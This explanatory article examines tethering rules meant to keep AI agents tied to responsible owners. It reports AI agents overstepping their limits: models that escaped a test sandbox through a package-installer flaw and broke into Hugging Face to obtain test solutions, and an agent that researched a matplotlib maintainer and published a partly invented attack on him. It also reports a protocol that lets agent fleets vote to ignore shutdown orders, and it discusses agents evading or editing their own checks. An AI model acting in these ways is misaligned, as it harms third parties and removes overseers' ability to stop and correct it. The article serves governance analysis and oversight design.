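# Tethering Rules for AI Agents: Abandonment, Deliberate Release and Enforcement

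## How AI agents come to have no owner

A tethering rule requires every running AI agent to stay tied to an identified person who is responsible for it. If that tie lapses, the agent must stop or lose the services it needs. These rules target ownerless agents, which are programs that keep acting in the world with no one who is both responsible for them and able to stop them.

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) inside a software loop that lets it plan, use tools and act with little human input. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents by two traits. They deal directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking website, whereas a chatbot replies and waits, and they can work from loose instructions that ordinary software could not follow. Many agents also need no further prompting once they start. *Who Can Say No?* (2026)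 calls an agent "a one-time instruction that keeps running", which wakes on a timer or an outside event, reads what is new and acts on it. It is hard to say how many agents there are. Bots took a rapidly growing share of web traffic in 2025, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026), but not all bots are language-model agents.

### What an operator supplies

The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and controls its accounts, keys and computing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) lists the operator's visible jobs as paying, providing the computing, setting the goal and answering for the consequences. It adds two that people tend to overlook, noticing when the agent has strayed and correcting it. The paper is a work of speculative design built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, but its list also applies to agents today.

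Whether anyone besides the operator can stop an agent depends on where its model runs. Many agents call a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs the model on its own machines and can close a customer's account. Other developers, including Meta and Alibaba, have published open weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which anyone can download, run and alter. An operator who runs such a model on computers they own or rent is self-hosting, and has no model provider that could cut off the agent.

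Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, give the example of a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed model of 27 billion parameters. A regulator who watches data centres would never see it. They also stress the role of the harness, the software around the model that holds its instructions, memory and permissions. *Agents of Chaos* describes OpenClaw, one such harness, as an open-source program that connects a language model to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels. Anyone can copy and rework an open-source harness within hours, so a safeguard in the harness lasts only as long as the operator wants it.

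### How the tie breaks

The most common way for an agent to lose its owner is for the owner to forget about it. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja 2024), Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, discusses "set-it-and-forget-it" programs. He observes that most paid services require regular payments, so the service ends when the customer loses interest, and the billing records lead back to a person. An agent can run without regular payments if somebody buys ten years of computing in advance or endows it with enough money to run on its own, as people do for a cemetery plot. It can then keep running when, in Zittrain's words, "whoever got it started might be long gone". A payment card that nobody checks, or a self-hosted machine that needs only electricity, has nearly the same effect.

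There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, while only one in five had a process for retiring them. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper cautions that the numbers are rough. An unapproved agent is also different from an ownerless one, since some employee started it and may well still be using it. The low share with a retirement process matters more here, because it affects what happens when that employee leaves. The agent's keys and scheduled tasks remain, and unless a colleague takes the agent over or cancels its access, it keeps working for a job that no longer exists. If the whole organisation closes, there may be no colleague left to do either.

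An agent can also lose its owner when a private operator dies. Hu and Fangting focus on agents that live on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of independent computers keep, so that no single party can switch it off. Such an agent can hold its own digital money and pay its own bills. It becomes ownerless when its owner dies or loses the secret key that controls it, or when the online collective in charge of it stops voting. The ledger does not record the change. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone who adds money to its account, even decades later, restarts it.

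Hu and Fangting call these agents "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals gone wild. They predict that the agents will drift from their original purpose, because the environment goes on rewarding whatever keeps them funded and nobody checks their behaviour against that purpose. This prediction relies heavily on observations of a single experimental system. Even if it is wrong, the agents still have nobody to correct them, and an agent that never drifts can do harm by following an instruction that no longer makes sense.

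Some people want their agents to have no owner from the outset. The policy writer Dean Ball says in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some with considerable resources, who told him they intend to release swarms of ownerless agents. The motives he reports are simple. Some see the release as performance art, and others believe that mere computation can never be unsafe. Ball names none of these people, and his account doesn't show how many will act on their intentions.

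Agents can also escape their owners. Ball thinks the first agents with no human owner may break out of a company's training or testing environment, or out of a commercial deployment, and find the means to sustain themselves. An early precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet far beyond what its author, Robert Tappan Morris, had intended. Zittrain recalls that the experts who ran the network's machines could remove it fairly easily because the community was so small.

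An agent that ignores its owner still has an owner. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how an OpenClaw agent belonging to Meta's director of AI safety began deleting her inbox in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. She had no control for a few minutes, but everyone knew the agent was hers, and she knew which machine to go to.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was disobedience on a far larger scale, but it too left ownership intact. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing several of its models on a benchmark of hacking skill, in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the test's solutions. The Washington Examiner's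 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack over six days. No human approved it, but the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI paid for the computing they ran on throughout. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that someone could, as a last resort, have unplugged the machines, and he calls the agents rogue but not sovereign. OpenAI named itself as the operator, then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had taken part. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the week before OpenAI announced whose agents they were. An owned agent can look ownerless to the people it harms if nothing about it identifies its operator.

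### Nobody to answer, or nobody able to stop it

An AI agent can be left with someone who answers for it but no one who can stop it, or the reverse. Hu and Rong build their analysis on this distinction, describing an accountability gap, in which no one can identify a person or organisation to hold responsible for a system, and an incapacitation gap, in which the responsible party is known but action against them does not stop the system.

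The accountability gap here arises when no responsible person can be found. This is narrower than the familiar complaint about large organisations, where many people contribute to a harm and it is hard to divide responsibility among them. For example, someone using a false name takes a model that strangers modified, runs it on computing power rented from an anonymous market, and gives it its own wallet. A regulator then has nobody to fine and no address for a court order, though the agent might still be easy to halt if somebody found the machine it runs on.

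The Tornado Cash case illustrates the incapacitation gap, although it involves no AI. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that pools and redistributes digital money so that outsiders cannot match senders with recipients. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The service kept processing transactions while he was in custody, because its code ran on a ledger that neither he nor the court could alter.

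Hu and Rong conclude that either gap alone defeats ordinary regulation. Such regulation works by what they call "normative address": it directs rules at someone who can understand and follow them, and assumes that this person's compliance will change what the system does. This includes punishment after the fact, but also licensing rules directed at applicants and design laws directed at the engineers who must build the required safety features.

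The ways an agent can become ownerless differ in how far they open the accountability and incapacitation gaps. If the operator has forgotten the agent but is alive and has a billing record, the agent is ownerless only in practice, until somebody finds the operator and tells them. An owner who has lost the key opens only the incapacitation gap, and may want the agent stopped as much as anyone does. An owner's death tends to open both gaps, unless an heir has the passwords or a hosting company shuts off the service. Releasing an agent under a false name opens the accountability gap, and a releaser who also chooses infrastructure that nobody can switch off deliberately opens both.

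### Where the idea of a tether came from

Zittrain argued for a standing link between agent and person in a 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", and explained his reasoning further in the interview. He compares the problem to space junk, which nobody is responsible for clearing and which grows with each collision. He also complains that nobody keeps an inventory of where AI models are running or who set them up, and he expects labels to be much easier to attach now than after agents are everywhere. He proposes that agents owe duties of loyalty to their users, along with one mechanism for winding agents down and another for tracing them.

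Zittrain's proposal for winding down agents borrows from internet routing. Every packet of data carries a number called its "time to live". Each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and the router where it reaches zero discards the packet, so a misdirected packet cannot circle forever. Zittrain wants agents to halt after a similar limit on their number of steps, until a human revives them. Some kinds of agent might get a higher limit than others, and people would question an agent whose label showed a million steps.

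He suggests tracing agents through a label on their network traffic that works like a car's licence plate. The label would identify the sender as an agent and provide a way to reach the person behind it without showing that person's name to everyone. To encourage operators to adopt labels, the law could cap the liability of those who use them. Agents could still operate without labels, but a pizza shop that received an order for a thousand pizzas from an unlabelled agent would have reason to check who placed it.

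*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends "tethering AI agents to human-backed legal entities" through unique identifiers. It goes further than Zittrain on enforcement, proposing that agents by custom refuse to serve or trade with any agent that lacks such a link. An entity backed only by other AI agents would not count as human-backed.

All these proposals may depend on the operator's cooperation. The packet limit works because routers enforce it, whoever sent the packet, but an agent's steps mostly take place inside a harness that its operator controls, and someone who self-hosts an open-weight model can delete the counter. Hu and Rong object to agent identifiers on similar grounds, since identifiers require someone in a position to assign them, and nobody is when a pseudonymous operator uses open infrastructure. This suggests that a tether should stop agents abandoned through neglect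 but not those released deliberately. An operator who wants an ownerless agent will not cooperate at all, while a forgetful one has to cooperate only once, at the start, after which the neglect itself triggers the stop.

Both halves of the claim need qualification. Careless people may never switch a tether on, or may automate its renewal and then forget about it. The same agent can also involve both intent and neglect. Zittrain imagines someone who spends $500 on a bot that makes another person miserable wherever that person appears online, and who later forgets the grudge. A time limit that the operator had to install would not help, because someone buying such a bot would have no reason to install one. A limit imposed by the company that sold the computing would end the harassment soon after the buyer lost interest.

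Whether an agent can keep running without an owner depends partly on how much it needs from people other than its operator. Hu and Rong cite research showing that sanctions sharply cut Tornado Cash's traffic because intermediaries complied, although the code stayed in place. Agents built on large language models may be more exposed to such pressure than a simple payment program, since they cost real money to run and even an operator who refuses every tether has to get computing power from somewhere. Ball considers the cost of running them the only intrinsic limit on their copying themselves indefinitely.

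## How a tether works and who must cooperate

Two proposals each supply roughly half of a tether. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry that links agents to people, and Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, specifies a permission that expires unless the agent keeps renewing it. Neither specifies a regular renewal by the owner, but adding one to the two proposals makes a design concrete enough to test.

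### Registration

Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Leo Wu is a programme manager there. Their proposal came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, other industry, and standards and regulatory bodies.

Suppose a small travel firm runs an agent that rebooks customers after cancelled flights. The firm registers the agent with a third-party registry, which records the firm as the agent's principal, the legal person it acts for. The registry then issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code that the agent shows to the airlines and hotels it deals with. Like the label Zittrain proposed, the code reveals nothing by itself, but an airline that suffers harm can send it to the registry and ask who is behind it. In identity systems,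 "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty gets a different code, so an airline and a hotel can't match their records to track the same agent.

The registry can also hold a profile of the agent. Hadfield and colleagues would expect every profile to list the models the agent uses, its principal, what it is authorized to do and who granted that authority. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts in escrow and release them only through due process of law, if the agent has done harm. This partly answers the question, left open by *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, of who may ask an intermediary for the identities it holds and on what grounds. That paper also warns that any such scheme collects personal data that could leak, and that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

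Checking is voluntary, so an airline may ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips, just as people need identification to open an account but not to pay in cash. They think the scheme could start without new laws, although governments could require registration.

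An owner can fork an agent into different versions, clone it or merge it with another, so the registry has to record how agents are related. Hadfield and colleagues say the same rules must suit an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds and one that exists for 20 years. The proposal doesn't require the principal to confirm a registration once it exists, which is a problem for the 20-year agent. If the travel firm closes, an airline can still trace the agent, but only to a company that no longer exists, and the agent goes on rebooking flights. Registration narrows the accountability gap that Hu and Rong describe, but by itself does little about the incapacitation gap.

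### A permission that runs out

Aylward's draft sets a time limit. Under AIGA, an agent sends a report on its condition and a summary of its activity log at regular intervals to an authority, one of a network of regional bodies that certify agents. If all is well, the authority sends back a liveness token, a short-lived, signed digital document. The token identifies the agent's cryptographic key and the installation it runs on, and it carries an expiry time. Any service that relies on the token must check the signature, the expiry time, and whether the authority has withdrawn the agent's certificate. Once the token expires, services should no longer trust the agent at its certified level.

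How often an agent must check in depends on its risk. In Aylward's table, which he calls illustrative, chatbots check in every 24 hours, coding assistants every hour and trading bots every five minutes, while agents that run critical infrastructure stay in continuous contact. But another part of the draft lets the two lowest tiers work offline indefinitely. A chatbot or coding assistant that lost its token could keep running, and the loss would matter only when it used a service that asked for one. Most hobbyists' agents would probably fall into these tiers, so the draft puts the weakest limit on agents that are easy to forget.

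AIGA is far from being a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In July 2026 the IETF's tracker listed Aylward's draft as an individual submission, outside all the streams that lead to publication. Its expiry date, 30 July 2026, has passed, and the previous version, Aylward (2025), had already expired. The IETF asks readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress. AIGA is best read as a detailed proposal, with no evidence yet that anyone runs it.

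For ownerless agents, the bigger problem is who checks in. In AIGA, the agent's own software sends the report, and nothing in it comes from the owner. If the travel firm closed, its agent could go on collecting liveness tokens for years, because the token attests to the state of the software. Aylward mentions periodic recertification, which might bring the operator back into the process, but he gives no interval.

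A tether against abandonment therefore needs a second clock that only a person can reset. Somebody at the travel firm confirms, say once a day, that the firm still wants the agent running. As long as the latest confirmation is current, the registry issues tokens that last a few minutes each. When the firm misses a confirmation, the registry stops issuing tokens, the last one expires, and every service that checks tokens refuses the agent. The firm can also revoke the permission early by telling the registry to stop. An owner can defeat the second clock by having a script send the confirmations.

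Early revocation works only if tokens are short-lived. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that revoking a token is "extremely hard or even impossible" when a service checks it entirely offline, because the service has no way to learn of the revocation. One remedy in the paper is to have tokens expire after about five minutes and make agents refresh them. No owner could approve the resulting 288 refreshes a day by hand, so token refreshes need a separate schedule from the owner's approvals.

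Frequent confirmation stops abandoned agents sooner, but it also stops agents whose owners are only temporarily out of reach. If an owner disappears at a random moment, the agent runs on for half an interval on average and a whole interval at worst. Daily confirmation therefore leaves an abandoned agent running for about 12 hours on average, and monthly confirmation for about 15 days. But daily confirmation also stops the agent of an owner who is in hospital or on a long flight. That is a nuisance if the agent rebooks flights, but if it monitors a patient, stopping it could do more harm than letting it run unattended. AIGA has a restricted mode in which an agent may only perform pre-approved safe operations and talk to the authority. A tether could use a similar mode as a first step before a full stop.

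### Where the check happens

An expired token stops an agent only if some piece of software refuses the agent, and whoever controls that software can decide to let the agent through.

The check is easiest to put in the agent's own harness, which can compare the expiry time with the clock and shut down. The operator can remove this check, and so can an agent that has permission to edit its own files. AIGA tries to prevent both by putting the check in a kernel, a protected component that the agent cannot modify and that intercepts actions such as running code or using the network. From the medium tier upwards, the kernel runs in special hardware that can prove to the authority which code it is running. In the two lowest tiers, the kernel only computes a checksum of its own code.

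Even the hardware version protects only agents that include the kernel. An operator who self-hosts an open-weight model can choose a harness without one, and will notice the difference only if a host or service refuses the agent. AIGA also gives agents in its two highest tiers a way to resist revocation. If a fleet receives a shutdown order that looks anomalous, such as one to shut down a hospital, it can ignore the order if more than three quarters of its agents vote to do so. The fleet then enters restricted mode and alerts a human board. Aylward includes the vote in case somebody hijacks the authority, but a fleet could also use it against a legitimate order.

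A host, meaning a model provider or a company that rents out computers, can run the check from outside the agent. If the token lapses, the host stops answering the agent's model calls or switches off the machine the agent runs on. Neither the operator nor the agent can delete this check, but the host can, and the operator can move to a host that doesn't run one. An operator who runs the agent on a home computer is also the host, and so controls the check.

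AIGA would have cloud providers refuse service to agents on a quarantine list that the authority publishes every 15 minutes. The list can include only agents that someone has already identified. To block agents that never registered, providers would have to refuse every agent without a token, which would require knowing which of their customers' programs are agents.

The services an agent uses, such as websites, payment companies and other agents, can also ask for the token, and only the service can remove its own check. If the token lapses, the agent keeps running for as long as money or electricity lasts, but it can no longer book a flight or move money through any service that checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that restricting what an agent can interact with also restricts the harm it can do. The weakness is that each service decides for itself whether to check. Under the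 registry proposal, an airline is free to ignore identity altogether, so an agent with a lapsed permission can still book a flight if it finds one airline that does.

A check in an abandoned agent's own software can be enough to enforce the tether, provided the agent does not alter the check. If someone deliberately released the agent, only hosts and services can enforce the tether.

### Sub-agents and unfinished work

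The travel firm's agent might start one sub-agent to search for flights and another to reserve hotels, and give each a credential, a digital key that lets it use certain services on the agent's behalf. These credentials can remain valid after the permission they came from has ended.

Suppose the firm renews its agent's permission for 24 hours at 9:00 on Monday morning and then closes for good. The permission lapses at 9:00 on Tuesday, but at 8:59 the agent starts a sub-agent and issues it a credential that lasts seven days. The sub-agent can keep making bookings until 8:59 the following Tuesday, almost eight days after the firm last renewed the permission, although the tether was supposed to allow only one. If sub-agents can issue fresh seven-day credentials to sub-agents of their own, each generation adds nearly another week and the chain can continue indefinitely.

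*AIP* (2026), the specification of an identity protocol for agents, closes this gap. An agent can pass on only part of its own authority, and a credential that expires later than its parent fails verification. The sub-agent created at 8:59 would get one minute. The protocol also caps a chain at three handovers by default, and short-lived sub-agents typically get credentials that last minutes. The expiry rule matters more than the cap, since without it three generations of fresh seven-day credentials could keep the firm's agents running for up to 22 days after the last renewal.

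The expiry rule works only where services check every link. A service that checks only the sub-agent's credential treats it as valid for seven days. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, each token can point to its parent, and the service follows the chain upwards to check that every link is still valid. This adds a delay that grows with the length of the chain.

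An owner who is still around may want to stop everything at once without waiting for expiry. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity system in which deleting an agent also revokes the agents descended from it and their keys. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that this can stop too little and too much at the same time.

Their example is a remote worker agent that serves two authorisers, A and B. Work for A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. A's controller then cancels the task, receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the token and sees the local program exit. But the message is still in the queue, so the worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. Deleting the worker would prevent this but also destroy its valid work for B. Leaving it alone could let A's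 leftover task continue under B's authority. Zhu and Wang would let the worker continue only after a fresh decision that B's authority alone covers the task. They credit *VERA* (2026) with also aiming to spare agents that have another valid authoriser.

Common tools do not reliably stop an agent. According to *Airlock* (2026), A2A, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, lets an operator cancel tasks only one at a time and does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that in every one, an action could still take effect after the caller had cancelled the run, depending on how the tool ran.

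Zhu and Wang propose stopping an authorisation in two stages. First, the issuer retires the permission so that nobody can create new credentials under it. Each service then puts up a "fence", after which it rejects any action that relies on the retired permission, including actions the agent had already scheduled. In their tests, a scheduled action went through in both runs that used cancellation alone, and in a run where the issuer had retired the permission but the service had no fence. With the fence in place, the service rejected the same action in both runs. All 17 test cases ran locally with dummy actions and no live services, so they support the logic of the design but do not measure how often real services would let such actions through.

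Some services can't take part because they offer no way to inspect or block pending work and set no time limit on it. With such a service, an outside observer can't tell whether an agent has stopped or still has a delayed action waiting. Zhu and Wang prove this, and their system reports these cases as indeterminate so that a lack of activity is never counted as a successful stop.

For an abandoned agent, the kind of leftover work matters a lot. A queued booking goes through once, but a scheduled job, or a webhook that restarts the work whenever some outside event occurs, can run for years. Zhu and Wang list both among the things that can carry authority past a shutdown. A tether that lets one last payment through has mostly worked, but if it leaves a nightly job running on a permanent key, that job is now the ownerless agent.

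### How many ownerless agents a tether would stop

How much a tethering rule achieves depends on how agents lose their owners. For each origin, take its share of all ownerless agents (s), the fraction of those agents that have a tether (a), and the fraction of those tethers that stop the agent when they should (r). The share of ownerless agents that tethers stop is the sum of the products:

C = (s × a × r for abandoned agents) + (s × a × r for released agents)

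Reliability here includes the failures above, such as automated confirmations and credentials that outlive their parent. Other origins can have their own terms. For an agent that escapes from a company's test environment, adoption might be high but reliability close to zero if the agent finds computing and services that don't require a token.

Suppose that 80 per cent of abandoned agents have a tether, that 90 per cent of those tethers work, and that nobody who releases an agent on purpose gives it a tether.

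| Mix of 100 ownerless agents | Abandoned agents stopped | Released agents stopped | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 abandoned, 10 released | 90 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64.8 | 10 × 0 = 0 | about 65 |
| 10 abandoned, 90 released | 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 90 × 0 = 0 | about 7 |

The mix of abandoned and deliberately released agents matters far more than the quality of the tether. If most ownerless agents were released deliberately, giving every abandoned agent a tether that never fails raises the total only from 7 to 10.

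Even if 80 per cent of all agents have tethers, the share among abandoned agents may be lower, since operators who abandon agents are probably less careful than average. Suppose half of all agents belong to careful operators, who tether 95 per cent of their agents and abandon 1 per cent. The other half belong to careless operators, who tether 65 per cent and abandon 10 per cent. Overall adoption is 80 per cent, but among abandoned agents it is only about 68 per cent. In the mix with 90 abandoned agents, tethers then stop about 55 instead of 65.

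Counting agents also ignores differences in harm. If each released agent did ten times as much harm as an abandoned one, tethers in the 90/10 mix would stop 65 per cent of the agents but only about a third of the harm. Abandoned agents could instead be the more harmful ones, since a forgotten company agent may hold working payment details and access to customer records, while an agent released as an art project may hold neither.

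Hosts and services can stop released agents without the operators' consent by refusing agents that have no tether. If they stopped half of the released agents, the total stopped in the 10/90 mix would rise from 7 to about 52.

### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a service that agents need and whose provider can refuse agents without a tether. It must meet four conditions to work, and if it fails any of them, untethered agents can get past it.

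A tether that relies on a service works only if agents need that service. Every agent needs computing, but many have no use for a bank account. The harassment bot that Zittrain imagines could do without payment services if its buyer had paid for computing in advance.

The provider must be able to recognise an agent. A registered agent shows its identifier, while an unregistered one using an ordinary browser can look like a person. A provider could ask every visitor to prove that they are human, but this inconveniences everybody, which Hadfield and colleagues list among the drawbacks of identity systems.

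A tether also works only if agents have no substitute service that skips the checks. Hadfield and colleagues warn that tight restrictions on payments might drive agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and little oversight. A single lenient provider may defeat the rule if it can serve every agent the others turn away.

Finally, the provider needs a reason to enforce. Each agent it refuses may be a lost customer, and Hadfield and colleagues cite a Cloudflare report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. Aylward would reward compliance with access to large customers, cheaper liability insurance and limits on legal liability, but most of these rewards go to the operators of certified agents. A cloud company or website that refuses agents would need its own reason, such as losses from fraud or legal liability for the agents it lets in.

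## A hobbyist's neglected agent: the matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Nobody outside knew who ran the agent, and its operator came forward about six days later, but only anonymously. The operator had been in touch with the agent throughout, so the case shows what a tether can do about an owner who stays in contact but barely pays attention.

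### The rejection and the attack

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Low-quality proposals written with AI had put so much strain on the maintainers, who review changes proposed by outsiders, that the project now required a human who could show they understood the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts on the incident, Shambaugh describes closing MJ Rathbun's proposal as routine.

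The proposal replaced one way of stacking arrays with another, which cut the time for a test operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. It was a response to a request the maintainers had set aside as practice for newcomers. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that Shambaugh closed the proposal on 11 February because he had read on the agent's website that it was an OpenClaw agent, and the request was for humans.

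The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words, some of it invented, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It published the post on its own blog and linked to it from the closed proposal. According to a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun 2026), everything from the submission to the attack happened within two hours. The second post also lists next steps, including documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

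According to Mossdorf, the agent apologized a day later. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly when people had followed a link straight to its blog. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

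The agent did nearly all of this on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Shambaugh used GitHub's public activity records to work out that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into that period.

### How the operator ran it

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, the harness behind MJ Rathbun. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, he launched it as Clawdbot and renamed it twice in the last week of January 2026. OpenClaw runs in the background on the user's own computer and can connect to email, calendars and smart-home devices. A plain text file, SOUL.md, sets the agent's personality, and the default version invites the agent to rewrite it.

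In his fourth post, Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran the agent with its own accounts on a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from their own files). They switched between models from several providers so no one company could see everything the agent did.

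The operator told the agent to set up scheduled tasks for almost everything and to manage the schedule itself. The agent used these tasks to check for mentions, find projects, propose changes and answer comments. The operator also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work without receiving messages. The operator's messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported that its attack had been badly received, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

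The operator also published a version of SOUL.md, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to stand down when it is right. It contains none of the tricks people use to get past a model's safety training. The operator did not know when some of the most combative lines were added, so either the operator had forgotten writing them or the agent had added them.

### Doubt about how far the agent acted alone

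Nobody has verified the operator's account, and the public records cover only what the agent did on GitHub. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an agent. His evidence for autonomy is that the research and the long posts came too fast for someone working by hand, and that the operator's own writing looks quite different, even in the shape of the apostrophes.

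He also takes the 59 hours of activity as good evidence of autonomy. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, since a person would have slept, but it reveals little about what set off the attack, because a single message from the operator at the eighth hour would have been enough. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, similarly writes that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but that an owner can also easily prompt one to do it. AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026) files the case under a heading that includes "allegedly".

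This doubt matters more for a tether's expiry than for its identifier. The identifier helps the victim whether the operator ordered the attack or didn't notice it. The expiry helps only if the operator has stopped paying attention, since an operator who wants the attack will also renew the permission.

### How many OpenClaw agents run unattended

Security companies scan the internet for machines that respond like an OpenClaw control panel. For its January count, Censys searched for pages with the titles the software used under its two earlier names. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports what the security firm Bitsight saw over about two weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers an early count by another firm, SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts's *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives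 SecurityScorecard's later peak and the results of a new search of Censys data. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites the highest figure. The latest figure comes from ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios story.

| Date in 2026 | Instances | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Cruz, instances seen in the period |
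| Early count, still rising | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine, on 28,663 internet addresses |
| February peak | 135,000 | CyberDesserts, from SecurityScorecard's software fingerprints |
| Late March | over 500,000 | *ASTELD*, from reported "live checks" |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, from Censys' software fingerprints |
| October | over 54,000 | ClawBeat, control panels in Censys data |

The two figures for late March differ by a factor of eight. The lower one is more trustworthy because CyberDesserts publishes the query and the scan date. CyberDesserts also warns that counts can vary a thousandfold depending on the scanning method.

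None of these figures measures neglect. An owner may use an exposed agent every day, and most of the instances Censys found in January still required an access token. Scans can also miss neglected agents. CyberDesserts points out that an agent drops out of the count when its owner closes the control panel's network port, even if the agent keeps running. MJ Rathbun worked by connecting outwards to GitHub, which requires no public control panel, so a scan might never have found it. The figures also include some machines that belong to companies rather than hobbyists.

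Missing updates are a better sign that nobody is looking after an agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. Someone who installed it in January and then lost interest would have missed all the fixes. *Infosecurity Magazine* reports that 63 per cent of the instances SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable to attack, but this is not an estimate of neglect either, since many people use software daily without updating it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a growing group of users, including students and office workers, who often lack the skills to recognise an attack.

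The October figure is not far below the March figure, even after months of public warnings. This could mean tens of thousands of owners set up an agent and never went back to it, or that new users have replaced those who left. Telling the two apart would require tracking the same machines over time.

### What an identifier would have changed

Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, but he had no way to reach the person running it. He had to appeal on his blog for OpenClaw users to check whether the agent was theirs, and ask anyone who claimed it to prove this by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. If the agent had carried the tether that combines Hadfield and colleagues' registry with Aylward's expiring tokens and a daily confirmation from the owner, he could have used its identifier to contact the registry the same day.

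Shambaugh might not have learned a name that day, since that could require due process, but the registry could have passed on a message at once. The case also supports keeping the name private at first. He found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

Passing on a message would have told the operator little, since the agent had already reported the criticism. The identifier would have mattered more because the registry would have known who the operator was. Without it, the operator could decide when to come forward and how much to admit. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." An operator whom a court could name would have had more reason to take the post down.

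The operator probably would not have registered voluntarily, because they had split the agent's activity between providers so that none could see all of it. They might have registered if GitHub had required it, since the experiment could not run without GitHub, but they might also have given a false name.

### What an expiry would have stopped, and when

The answer depends on what the operator would have done each day. If they had confirmed the permission on Tuesday evening, as the 59 hours began, and then forgotten about the agent, the attack would still have gone out at the eighth hour. The permission would have lapsed at the 24th hour, on Wednesday evening. If GitHub checked tokens, the agent would then have lost the remaining 35 hours of activity and any after that. It might also have been unable to publish its apology.

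A daily expiry would have prevented the attack only if the operator had last confirmed more than a day earlier. Otherwise, the interval would have had to be shorter than eight hours, which would mean waking the operator at night. An expiry can limit how long a neglected agent keeps doing harm, but it is badly suited to preventing an attack that takes two hours.

The real operator was reading and answering the agent's reports, so they would presumably have confirmed every day, and the tether would not have stopped the agent. Shambaugh guesses that the operator saw the story go viral and was too interested in the experiment to end it. He had to ask the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

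Stopping the agent also would not have removed what it had written. The attack stayed on the blog without any further work from the agent. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article about the incident with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later retracted it.

### Renewal by script

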